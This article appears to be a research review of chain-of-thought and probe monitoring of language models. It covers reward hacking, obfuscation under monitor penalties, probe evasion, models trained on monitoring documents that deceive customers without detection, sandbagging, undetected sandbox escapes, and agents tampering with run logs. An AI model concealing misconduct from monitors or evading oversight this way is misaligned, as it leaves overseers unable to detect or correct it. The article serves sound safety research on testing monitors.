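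| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The retraining used only science questions, so the other two rows show that some of the benefit carries over. However, the percentages are shares of a small loss. On the science questions, 56.3 percent is about 0.18 points on a four-point scale. Scores from two other judge models showed gains of about the same size.

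This is also the only recovery test in which rewarding length did about as well. When the researchers compared only CoTs of similar length, the retrained model scored 3.50 and the compressed one 3.40, so length probably explains only part of the gain. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that some training for shorter reasoning does not cause this damage, so there would be less to restore after such training.

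Both routes to better monitoring seem to appear here too. On a multiple-choice question about neural networks, the compressed model labelled the other options false without examining them, while the retrained model gave the same answer but checked each option. On a competition problem, the compressed model counted two roots that lay outside the allowed interval, or at least on its excluded endpoints. The retrained model excluded the endpoints and reached the correct answer. Written reasoning can change the answer as well as explain it, so a developer shouldn't expect a more complete CoT to leave behaviour unchanged.

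### Models that had not been degraded

The method can also help a model that nobody has deliberately made worse. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests. Monitors read part of each CoT and predicted whether the model would give an unsafe answer. On one set, HarmBench, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent, and a probe's rose from 71.4 to 80.2 percent. The CoTs also got shorter. When the researchers rewarded length, the CoTs got longer but the predictions got worse.

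Much of the gain on HarmBench came from removing misleading text. Before retraining, the model often wrote that it would comply with a harmful request and then refused. Among partial CoTs that led to safe answers, the share with a plan to comply fell from 68.8 to 23.6 percent, and the monitor's false alarm rate fell from 54.1 to 24.0 percent.

The model also gave fewer unsafe answers on HarmBench, so its behavior had changed. On SORRY-Bench, the rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 21.9 to 22.8 percent, but the monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 64.5 to 69.8 percent. This is the clearest sign that monitoring can improve without a large change in the model's overall behavior.

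Results were weaker on Scruples, the set of personal anecdotes where OpenAI had found very low monitorability. The researchers looked for passages in the CoT that measurably changed the probability of the final answer. When the prompt contained a cue towards one answer, the share of CoTs with at least one such passage rose from 24 to 32 percent. But the CoTs were about twice as long, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and such passages made up a smaller share of the text.

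### Copying the answer into the CoT

A model could also earn the information reward by writing its answer in the CoT before giving it. In the coding test, about 35 percent of the retrained model's CoTs contained copied output. When the researchers deleted the copied text and ran the monitor again, recall fell only from 37.4 to 35.6 percent. Among cheating programs whose CoTs contained no copied output, recall was 27.3 percent, still far above the original 1.4 percent.

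Copying may be rare because it adds little reward. On 50 science questions, the retrained model's ordinary CoTs got 97 percent of the reward that a bare copy of the answer would have got. CoTs that kept the reasoning and added the answer at the end got slightly more than either.

Models might copy the answer into their reasoning more often if told how the reward works. In the revised February paper, Anwar and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-OSS-120B a short hint that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of CoTs that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8 to 55.1 percent. The CoTs remained easy to read, and a judge model flagged a deliberate attempt to exploit the reward in only about 1 percent of responses. However, a more capable model might work out the reward without a hint.

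### What nobody has tested yet

The experiments don't show whether the improvements to a model's CoT would survive further training, such as ordinary reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether the method would be practical for agents that take many steps, because scoring alternative continuations takes more compute as a task gets longer.

No one has tested the October method against a model that is trying to get around it, either. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which develops three other training methods, includes two stress tests that would be useful here. One instructs the model to omit information relevant to its decision, and the other instructs it to avoid detection by a monitor.

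Anwar and colleagues checked whether retraining made it easier for GPT-OSS-120B to follow instructions about how to write its CoT. After adjustment for length, the compressed model complied about 6 percent of the time and the retrained versions 6 to 7 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, but the original model complied only about 3 percent of the time, so it had little control over its CoT to begin with. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra controlled most of its CoTs of around a thousand tokens. A model with that much control might learn to write informative CoTs by default and still be able to hide its reasoning when it had a motive to.

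The reward also doesn't train the model to write down motives that don't affect its output. If an honest CoT and a malicious one lead to the same edit, the edit is equally probable under both, so the reward is zero.

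## When training improves the signal but not the behaviour

A thermometer works the same way whatever the operator does with its readings, but a language model's readings depend on the same weights that training adjusts. When developers train a model to produce better readings, they may also change what those readings mean.

In the notation of the earlier sections,

y = C(θ)x

Here x is the amount of misconduct, y is the monitor's reading, θ stands for the model's weights, and C(θ) is the measurement map, which determines how strongly misconduct shows up in the CoT or the activations. Training changes x as well as C. If we treat θ as a single number, the product rule splits the change in the reading into two parts:

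dy/dθ = C(θ) × dx/dθ + dC/dθ × x

The dx/dθ term comes from a change in conduct, and the dC/dθ term comes from a change in how the same conduct registers. If the misconduct x is 10 and C is 1, the reading y = Cx is 10. It falls to 5 if either x or C halves. A developer who sees only y can't tell which has happened, and a penalty on y rewards both equally.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar split for a probe that reads a model's own activations during reinforcement learning. A penalty on the probe's score changes which texts the model tends to write. If the training software also passes the gradient through the probe into the activations, training can lower the score of an unchanged text, which is purely a change in C. A change in the text is harder to classify, because the new text may reflect better behaviour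 or only describe the old behaviour differently.

Researchers usually call the harmful outcome obfuscation. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention", because obfuscation suggests an intention to conceal and gradient descent has no intentions.

### A toy model of concealment

A toy model, which is only an illustration, shows how the two changes can happen together. A policy (the usual name for a model in RL) chooses an amount of misconduct h and an amount of concealment g to maximize

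h − h²/2 − λ(h − g) − kg²/2

An amount h of misconduct adds h − h²/2 to the policy's reward, so each additional unit adds less. The monitor's reading is h − g, where g is the amount of concealment, and the developer subtracts λ times that reading from the reward. Concealment also reduces the reward by kg²/2, perhaps because misleading reasoning makes the task harder. Setting the derivatives of the total reward to zero gives h = 1 − λ and g = λ/k.

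| Penalty λ | Cost of concealment k | Misconduct h | Concealment g | Reading h − g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A penalty of 0.5 halves the misconduct whether concealment is easy or hard, but the reading overstates the improvement, especially when concealment is easy. When k is 1, the reading falls to zero and the developer may conclude that the misconduct has stopped. When k is 10, the reading is 0.45, which is close to the true level.

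The fourth row assumes that the reading can't go below zero, so the policy gains nothing by concealing more misconduct than it commits. Once it conceals everything, a stronger penalty has no further effect. Misconduct can't fall below 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 when concealment is easy and about 0.09 when it is hard. Even hard concealment becomes worthwhile if the penalty is strong enough. In the last row, the true misconduct is ten times the reading.

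Nobody has measured k for a real model, but several experiments suggest what raises or lowers it.

### Penalizing the chain of thought

In the best-known experiment, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had a monitor read a model's CoT during RL and penalized the model when the CoT revealed a plan to reward hack (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). According to Zhou and Tao's *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), the experiment showed that such a penalty can suppress the visible evidence of reward hacking faster than the hacking itself.

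Zhou and Tao then tested how much a developer can learn from a low reading. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short Python programs that had to pass one visible test. The model could cheat by returning the answer expected by that test, and they used hidden tests to detect this. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its CoT the model had settled on its final answer, since a copied answer does not have to be worked out. They reduced the model's reward for settling early.

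They ran each of these two monitors three times, changing only the random seed. All six runs ended with a median reading of zero. In three of them the model cheated on 9 to 16 percent of attempts, and in the other three on 88 to 94 percent. For one monitor, the average reading was lowest in the run with the most cheating. The monitors may still have had some effect, because a run without a monitor ended with 98 percent cheating, but no one could have told from their readings which runs had less cheating.

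Their third monitor, a probe, failed for a more mundane reason. The researchers had validated it at the end of the program, but the training software read it at a later token, where its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. The model cheated on at least 95 percent of attempts in all three runs. The low score came from reading the probe at the wrong token, not from obfuscation, but it would have looked just as reassuring to a developer watching it.

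These runs deliberately used a weak limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, a setting where earlier research had found evasion to be common. The failure rates therefore can't be applied to other training setups. But in those setups too, a reading that training penalizes needs to be checked against the model's behaviour, which hidden tests made possible here.

### Pressure on outputs alone

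OpenAI's proposed remedy in 2025 was to train only against monitors that see the model's outputs but not its CoT. This removes the direct incentive to change the CoT, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that pressure on outputs can still make the CoT less revealing.

According to Anwar and colleagues, Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising outputs can also produce obfuscation that generalizes to tasks the model has not seen. A developer therefore can't assume that a penalty in one training environment affects the measurement map only there. If a model learns to write bland reasoning in a customer-service task, its reasoning about code may become less informative too.

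### Documents about monitoring

A model can also become harder to monitor without any reward or penalty. Anwar and colleagues took their deceptive customer-support agent from an experiment of this kind. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels fine-tuned eight models on synthetic documents that taught them a behaviour such as hiding product defects from customers. They then trained one version of each model on more documents about the behaviour, and another on documents saying that a monitor looks for signs of the behaviour in the CoT and that detection leads to shutdown. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of a CoT.

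Undetected deception was higher in the monitor-aware version of all eight models. For gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 3.1 to 50.9 percent of the cases that involved a defect. The monitor-aware version was still using its CoT, which seems to have helped it deceive. With reasoning on, 25.7 percent of all its responses deceived customers and escaped the monitor, whereas only 16.6 percent were deceptive at all with reasoning off.

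The effect was smaller when the model needed its CoT for the misconduct. In a harder task, the model had to construct a complete command to steal a credential. Detection fell by 7.4 percent on the turns when it constructed the command and by 22.5 percent on other turns, where it didn't need to mention the theft. In the toy model, k is higher when the revealing text helps with the task.

A model's control over its CoT probably lowers k. Across the eight models, CoT controllability had a correlation of 0.80 with the size of the drop in detection. A little training can raise controllability. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 240 examples of following instructions about how to reason, and their average controllability on other tasks rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. That is still low, but the models had not been trained to evade a monitor.

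Knowing about a monitor also made later penalties less effective. Haskins and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b programming problems with a loophole and penalized it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Versions that had read about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40 percent faster than versions that had not.

It is less clear what the models had learned. A commenter on the post suggests that the model was following an instruction not to reveal internal information to outsiders, and applied it to its CoT because it now believed outsiders could read it. The commenter points out that only evidence from the activations could show whether the model still used what it knew about the defect. The result for the monitor is the same whether or not this explanation is right, but the remedy might differ. If it is right, telling the model more clearly that the monitor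 is allowed to see internal information could be enough.

Haskins and colleagues say their results show that this can happen, not that it is likely in today's models. Their documents gave the models far more concentrated exposure to facts about monitoring than ordinary pretraining would, and their monitor was probably simpler than the best ones in use.

### When training against a probe fails

A model can't choose its activations as directly as it chooses its words, so activations might seem a safer source of rewards. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a probe to flag lies during the labelling of training data. A truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie scored −1, and an undetected lie scored 2.

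Suppose the probe catches a share t of all lies and the model can't affect which ones. The average lie is then worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is more than the truth only if t is below one third. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned by RL from its own answers, however, it lied in the overwhelming majority of cases whenever the probe caught less than about 70 percent of lies. At 70 percent, an average lie is worth −0.1. The likely explanation is that the model learned to tell lies that the probe would miss.

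Two other factors affected the result. With DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of paired answers and so gives the model little chance to explore, the models lied less than 25 percent of the time for realistic probes. A KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's outputs close to those of the starting model, also helped. With a probe that caught about 70 percent of lies, a stronger KL penalty brought lying close to zero. (The starting model was already fairly honest, and staying close to a dishonest one would be no help.)

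The probe in this experiment read the activations of the original model, which training didn't alter, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its words. Freezing the probe and the model it reads prevents one kind of change in C but not the other.

Evasion was also incomplete. A model trained against a probe that caught 57 percent of lies ended up lying 93 percent of the time, and nearly all of its lies scored below the probe's threshold. But many of them still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them while raising more false alarms.

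In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for the cause of such failures. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let it bypass the tests. Most runs ended in reward hacking, even though they penalized the model whenever a probe or a language-model judge flagged its answer.

They then replaced the real monitors with simulated ones, made by flipping a random share of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's blind spots but not random errors. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

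The models trained against probes first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Later, after cheating had become common, their activations shifted so that the same kind of answer received a lower probe score than before. The shift happened with an ordinary penalty on the reward and no gradient through the probe.

### When the probe stays accurate

Training can also make a model less honest while leaving a probe intact, if nobody trains against the probe. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked a small model whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. An unproved "yes" always received a reward, while a correct "no" received a larger one only if a checker accepted the supporting work. The starting model's work passed the check 77 percent of the time. If the reward is 1 for an unproved "yes" and 1.2 for a verified "no", attempting the honest answer yields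 0.92 on average, which is less than the model would get by bluffing.

When the model became much less honest under rewards of this kind, a probe fitted before training could still read the true answer from the activations. This part of the model's measurement map stayed the same even though its behaviour changed, as an overseer would hope with a sensor that played no part in training.

Some probes have also kept working after being used as rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own factual errors, using probes on a frozen copy of the model to supply the reward. After training, the probes identified good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's.

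The full system cut hallucinations by 58 percent, but that figure includes the effects of a monitor that pointed out likely errors and a step that chose the best of 32 attempts to fix each one. The trained model's own answers contained only 10 percent fewer hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues say that learning the task was easier for the model than evading the probe, and that this might change with more optimization.

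A different approach is to update the probe as the model changes. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models by passing the gradient through probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. When they kept a probe fixed, the model's activations moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary, but the model kept giving harmful answers. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common, and the selected models kept at least 95 percent of their performance on standard benchmarks. A newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as one trained on the original model.

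The improved behaviour wasn't always what a developer would have asked for. The models rarely refused, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. This response is harmless, but it suggests that the probe's score left much of the desired behaviour unspecified.

Fel and colleagues found that a probe could suppress reward hacking whether training used its score only as a reward or passed the gradient through it. The original probe stayed largely reliable in the first case but deteriorated substantially in the second, where a new linear probe restored monitoring.

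This doesn't fully agree with the shift that Wong and colleagues saw under an ordinary penalty. The difference may be that their models had already learned to cheat, so there was something to conceal. However, with a probe built from examples of the same loophole, the activations shifted in new runs even though cheating never became established. For now, a developer who uses a probe as a reward has to check afterwards whether the probe still works.

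### Finding out what happened to the information

A failed probe can mean that the model no longer represents a concept, or only that it represents the concept differently. Fel and colleagues separate these cases by relaxing the monitor in stages. They try the original probe, then a new linear probe, then a nonlinear one, then a probe at another layer, and finally a different model that reads the input or output.

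The experiment used an image model that had to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the model could succeed by looking at the background. One standard method tries to erase information about the background from a chosen layer. After training with it, the original probe's AUROC for the background was 0.44 and a new linear probe's was 0.59, both close to guessing. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. A developer who relied on the original probe would have thought the information was gone while the model could still use it.

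An alternative is to penalize a model for relying on a concept but still let it represent the concept. For instance, a model that screens job applications might represent an applicant's gender, as long as changing that part of the activations doesn't change the score. Applying penalties of this kind to the image model's last layer raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 51.6 percent to between 93 and 97.7 percent. Some of the penalties left the original probe almost perfect, but the ones that raised the model's accuracy most reduced the probe to roughly chance, so improving the behaviour did not always keep the signal readable.

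Refitting a probe amounts to estimating C again after training has changed it. Engineers also recalibrate sensors, but against a known reference, such as a known temperature. Developers can similarly check a probe against known examples of birds, harmful answers or failed tests, but they can't yet do this for an intention to deceive.

### Should developers train on monitoring signals?

One position is that developers should never train a model against its monitor. Libon and colleagues attribute the categorical version of this position for interpretability signals to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and offer their own results as evidence against it. A narrower version protects only the chain of thought and allows training on outputs. A ban is simple and keeps the monitor's reading meaningful. In the toy model, the reading is perfectly accurate when the penalty is zero.

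It also leaves misconduct at its maximum, so the developer needs some other way to reduce it, such as repairing the training environment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues against an unconditional ban because some forms of supervision of the reasoning process might greatly improve alignment, and a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange. The experiments on outputs and documents also show that a ban on direct pressure doesn't fully protect the CoT.

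A second position is that developers can train on one monitor if they check the result with another that plays no part in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend this as one of several precautions. This check works only if the monitors have different weaknesses. In three runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge used for training lost 43 percent of its accuracy, and three other language models with no role in training lost 30 to 34 percent. Most of the loss carried over to the other models, as one would expect from judges whose errors are correlated. Hidden tests are a better check, because whether a program works doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer is.

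A held-out monitor is also hard to keep separate from training. If it raises an alarm and the developer retrains the model until the alarm stops, the monitor has become part of training.

The third position is to use monitoring signals under constraints that make better conduct easier for the model than evasion. Cundy and Gleave advise using probes that catch more than 90 percent of lies, limiting exploration, and keeping the model close to a trusted starting point. They doubt the last is practical for frontier reasoning models, because developers now train them with ever weaker KL penalties.

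Wong and colleagues varied how strongly training penalized answers flagged by a monitor. Weak penalties didn't stop the cheating. Stronger ones reduced it but encouraged evasion, and under the strongest setting 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. With probes, dropping flagged answers from training was safer than penalizing them. It prevented any measurable shift in the activations, although some models still cheated in ways the probe had never been able to detect. With language-model judges, dropping flagged answers didn't help.

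Easier problems also helped, because the model could earn its reward honestly more often. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easy ones. In the toy model, using easier problems is like reducing the gain from misconduct instead of raising the penalty, and it puts no pressure on the reading.

Constraints seem the most useful option when developers can check behaviour independently, as they can for code with hidden tests. For deception that nobody can label, developers could not tell whether the constraints had worked, so the case for leaving at least the CoT and some probes out of training is much stronger.

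### The pressure from fixing what monitors find

A developer who never trains on a monitor will still usually act on its alarms. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that using chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors to find and repair loopholes in training environments may put evolutionary pressure on the CoT over many training runs.

Suppose a set of environments has ten loopholes that models exploit. Models mention exploiting eight of them in their CoTs, but not the other two. The monitor catches the eight exploits, and the developer fixes those loopholes. The next run has less cheating, but the monitor catches none of it. Its detection rate has fallen from 80 percent to zero even though C is unchanged for every loophole.

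The same thing happens when developers choose between models. Suppose two of ten candidates behave well, six misbehave openly and two misbehave without triggering the monitor. Discarding the six that the monitor flags raises the chance of picking a well-behaved model from 20 to 50 percent, but it raises the chance of picking one that misbehaves undetected by the same amount.

People can add to this pressure without meaning to. If human raters see a model's CoT, it may influence their ratings, which developers use to train reward models. If customers see it, the developer has a legal and commercial reason to make it look safe. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore makes no recommendation on whether developers should show CoTs to users.

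Developers can hardly leave known loopholes open to keep a monitor reliable. But they can record which monitors have influenced repairs, retraining or the choice of model, and each time a monitor does so, treat a lack of alerts from it as weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

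## Testing whether a model is monitorable, and retesting as it changes

Before relying on a monitor, overseers can check it on cases where they already know what the agent did. They have to run experiments because nobody has an equivalent of the rank test for a language model. Each result applies only to the versions of the model and monitor tested.

### Choosing what to detect and finding known cases

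The first step is to write down what the monitor has to detect and how often it may miss it. UK AISI's primer mentions mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, but these categories are too broad to test. "The agent edited a test so that its own code would pass" is narrow enough for two reviewers to agree on whether it happened. The tolerable miss rate depends on the harm. An overseer might accept missing one edited test in ten, because a code review may find it later, but want to miss fewer than one in a thousand thefts of the model's weights.

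Researchers then need cases with known answers. They can plant a hint, give the agent a secret side task, or leave a loophole that hidden tests will expose. Natural misconduct is more realistic, and at least one kind, cheating, is easy to find. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. But researchers who use a monitor to find natural cases will collect few of the cases that monitors miss. To avoid this, people have to label a random sample of all runs, including those that raised no alarm.

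The test also needs honest runs to measure false alarms. Some of these runs should look suspicious, such as one in which the agent deletes files because the user asked it to. Researchers who tune the monitor's threshold should do so on one set of cases and report the results on another.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a monitor catches all 100 cases of misconduct in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At a miss rate of 3 percent, this chance is still 4.8 percent. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance is exactly 5 percent:

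p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

A perfect score on 100 cases is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 percent. For other sample sizes, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Cases of misconduct | Misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If the 100 cases are ten versions each of ten scenarios, and the monitor treats every version of a scenario alike, the researchers have effectively tested only ten cases. A monitor that gets all ten right could still have a miss rate of about 26 percent.

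The bound also holds only if the cases resemble real misconduct. Suppose they leave out a kind that makes up a tenth of real misconduct, and the monitor misses all of it. The overall miss rate could then be nearly 13 percent: 10 percent from the missing kind and up to 2.7 percent from the rest. Adding more cases of the kinds already included could not bring that figure below 10 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A team that can review only one honest run in a thousand needs about 3,000 honest runs without a false alarm to be confident that the monitor's false alarm rate is low enough.

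### Editing the CoT and removing it

Recall, the share of misconduct that the monitor flags, doesn't show why the monitor succeeded. If it succeeded because the agent happened to write its plans down, it may fail once the agent stops doing so. Researchers can test whether the agent's behavior depends on its chain of thought by changing the chain of thought and watching what the agent does.

Suppose an agent writes that it will return the expected answers, and does so in 80 percent of reruns from that point. Researchers then replace this plan with one for a general solution and run the agent again. If cheating falls to 10 percent, the action depends on the text. If it stays at 80 percent, the agent's choice probably depends on something else, such as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they gave one version of a model the other version's CoT.

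Researchers can also paraphrase the CoT. If new wording with the same meaning changes the model's action, the model may be using a feature of the text that a reader would overlook, such as a private code.

If editing the text has an effect, the text matters, but it may still be incomplete because the model may have left out its motive. The text may also matter when an edit has no effect, since a model that notices a mistake in the edited text may ignore it and work out the answer again. The model's reaction may also be unusual because it would not have written the edited text itself.

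The next test prevents the model from writing any reasoning and checks whether it can still carry out the misconduct. If it fails, some of the necessary reasoning has to appear in the CoT, although it may look harmless there. If it succeeds, that reasoning might not be there for a monitor to detect, although the model may still write it down by default.

This test assumes that the model performs as well as it can. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, at least when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. A low score without a CoT could therefore mean either that the model can't do the task or that it is deliberately underperforming.

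### CoT-Control

A model that needs its CoT might still be able to disguise what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures one part of this ability. Each task combines an instruction about the CoT with a problem from an existing benchmark of academic questions, tool use or software repair. The instructions include avoiding certain relevant keywords, writing only in lowercase and adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction.

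Scores for the 13 reasoning models ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. The models usually understood the instruction, and many wrote in their CoT that they were breaking it but continued to do so. In one small open model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tried to raise the scores. Telling the models about a monitor helped slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the kinds of instruction used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds, such as instructions to leave out the spaces between words.

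OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It described the test as an early warning and promised to report the scores in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test's instructions include avoiding keywords, which is fairly close to hiding a plan, and writing in lowercase, which is not. An average over all the instructions could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

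Six months later, Astra could control most of its CoTs of around a thousand tokens. *Astra is hard to monitor* also describes a more direct test of evasion, in which OpenAI ran its monitors under ordinary conditions and then under adversarial ones, where it gave the model an incentive to evade them. The monitors' access varied, and some had access only to the prompts and the CoT. When asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI had seen no evidence of steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text.

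An adversarial test shows what a model can do under a particular kind of pressure, but not how often it would try to evade monitoring on its own. If the test doesn't elicit evasion, the researchers may just have chosen the wrong incentive.

### What UK AISI predicted in May

UK AISI tests models from several companies before release, so its results depend less on one developer's methods. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) assesses how well people will be able to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents as the systems improve. It draws on a literature review, its own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities.

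The experts expected chain-of-thought monitoring to get worse where it depends on a model's need to write down its reasoning. Many thought that training models to be easier to oversee could eventually become a central safeguard, although most methods for doing so were at an early stage. The experts disagreed about whether these methods would work outside training, whether architectures that reason in activations would become dominant, and how much researchers can learn from honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave.

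In a personal comment on the report, Taylor called oversight at the time "pretty decent". Overseers could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad, either from its chain of thought or because it admitted it. But Taylor suspected that oversight was easier then than it might become, mainly because models were getting better at subverting it and recognising their situation, and were taking on tasks that people find harder to understand.

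### What UK AISI measured by December

On 2 December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, UK AISI published results from its tests of new models since May, some of which showed a faster decline than it had anticipated. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported the main figures:

| Property that helps a monitor | Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
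| The model needs to write down its reasoning | Mathematics with no written working | Problems worth up to about 6 minutes of a strong student's time | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| The model has little control over its CoT | Instructions to leave out specified content | Less able to comply | More able, but not consistently over tens of thousands of words |
| The model's actions give it away | Escaping a simulated sandbox while a monitor checks only actions | Under 15% of attempts succeed undetected | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) and 32% (an undisclosed company's model, code-named DERWENT) |
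| The model doesn't adapt to being tested | Looking for signs of awareness in the CoT | No comparable figure | Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs |

The first row shows the largest change, a nearly sevenfold increase over the best earlier model. The minutes are estimates of difficulty, and the institute's September estimate for Astra was 30 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is uncertain because Astra was close to the top of the scale. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Even the low end of Astra's plausible range, 8 minutes, is above their 2028 figure.

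The second row is weaker evidence of a practical problem, because the models were following explicit instructions and the institute has no data on how often they leave things out unprompted.

The sandbox test comes closest to measuring a real failure. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, and these results are for the least protected version. The institute tested a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The model refused in 64 percent of runs. It escaped undetected in 45 percent of the remaining runs, or about 16 percent of all runs. The 45 percent figure is more relevant to what the model can do when it tries. Estimating how often escapes would happen in use also requires the refusal rate, which could fall if someone found a way around the refusals.

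The monitor in this test could not read the CoT, so the result doesn't show how many escapes a CoT monitor would have caught. Nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions did trigger an alarm. This fits the institute's view that monitoring remains useful when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The institute sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

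Evaluation awareness makes all the other results harder to interpret. A model can consider whether a task is a test without concluding that it is one, but a model that suspects a test may behave better or reason differently. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after someone told them about a monitor. If a test finds no problems with such an agent, that result may not hold in ordinary use.

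The companies report similar declines. 凤凰网科技 also reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring of internal workloads. Their chains of thought remained transparent in these cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. An acceptance test should therefore cover the logging system too, because a monitor can't detect what an agent has removed from the record.

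### When to test again

These changes happened within months, so a developer can't rely on an old test result for a new model. The tests to repeat first depend on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat first |
| --- | --- |
| New base model or architecture | The misconduct tasks without a CoT |
| More reinforcement learning, or training on model-generated data | CoT control, edits to the CoT, and recall |
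| A different length of reasoning | Recall at the new length |
| New instructions that mention monitoring | Recall, and how much the agent writes |
| New monitor | Recall and false alarms, using saved transcripts |

The first two rows follow from OpenAI's November study of how development choices affect monitorability. In the last row, the agent hasn't changed, so the developer can reuse old transcripts and the test takes far fewer resources.

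UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the agent and monitor often change together, because developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. If recall stays at 90 percent, the new agent may still be harder to monitor, with a better monitor making up the difference. Testing the new agent with the old monitor as well would reveal this.

Small tests can also miss a decline. Suppose a monitor's recall falls from 95 to 90 percent, which doubles the share of misconduct it misses. If researchers test the old and new models on separate sets of cases, they need about 430 cases of misconduct in each set to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They also need some new cases for each retest, because if a developer has repaired a monitor until it passes a particular test, passing again is weak evidence that the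 monitor works.

### Safety cases based on CoT monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases and has so far relied partly on CoT monitoring. A safety case that relies on CoT monitoring might have four steps: the agent can't do serious harm without extended reasoning, the CoT reveals enough of that reasoning, the monitor recognises it, and someone stops the agent in time. The tests without a CoT give evidence about the first step, edits and controllability tests about the second, and recall about the third. If the agent no longer needs to write down its plan, the argument fails even if recall is high.

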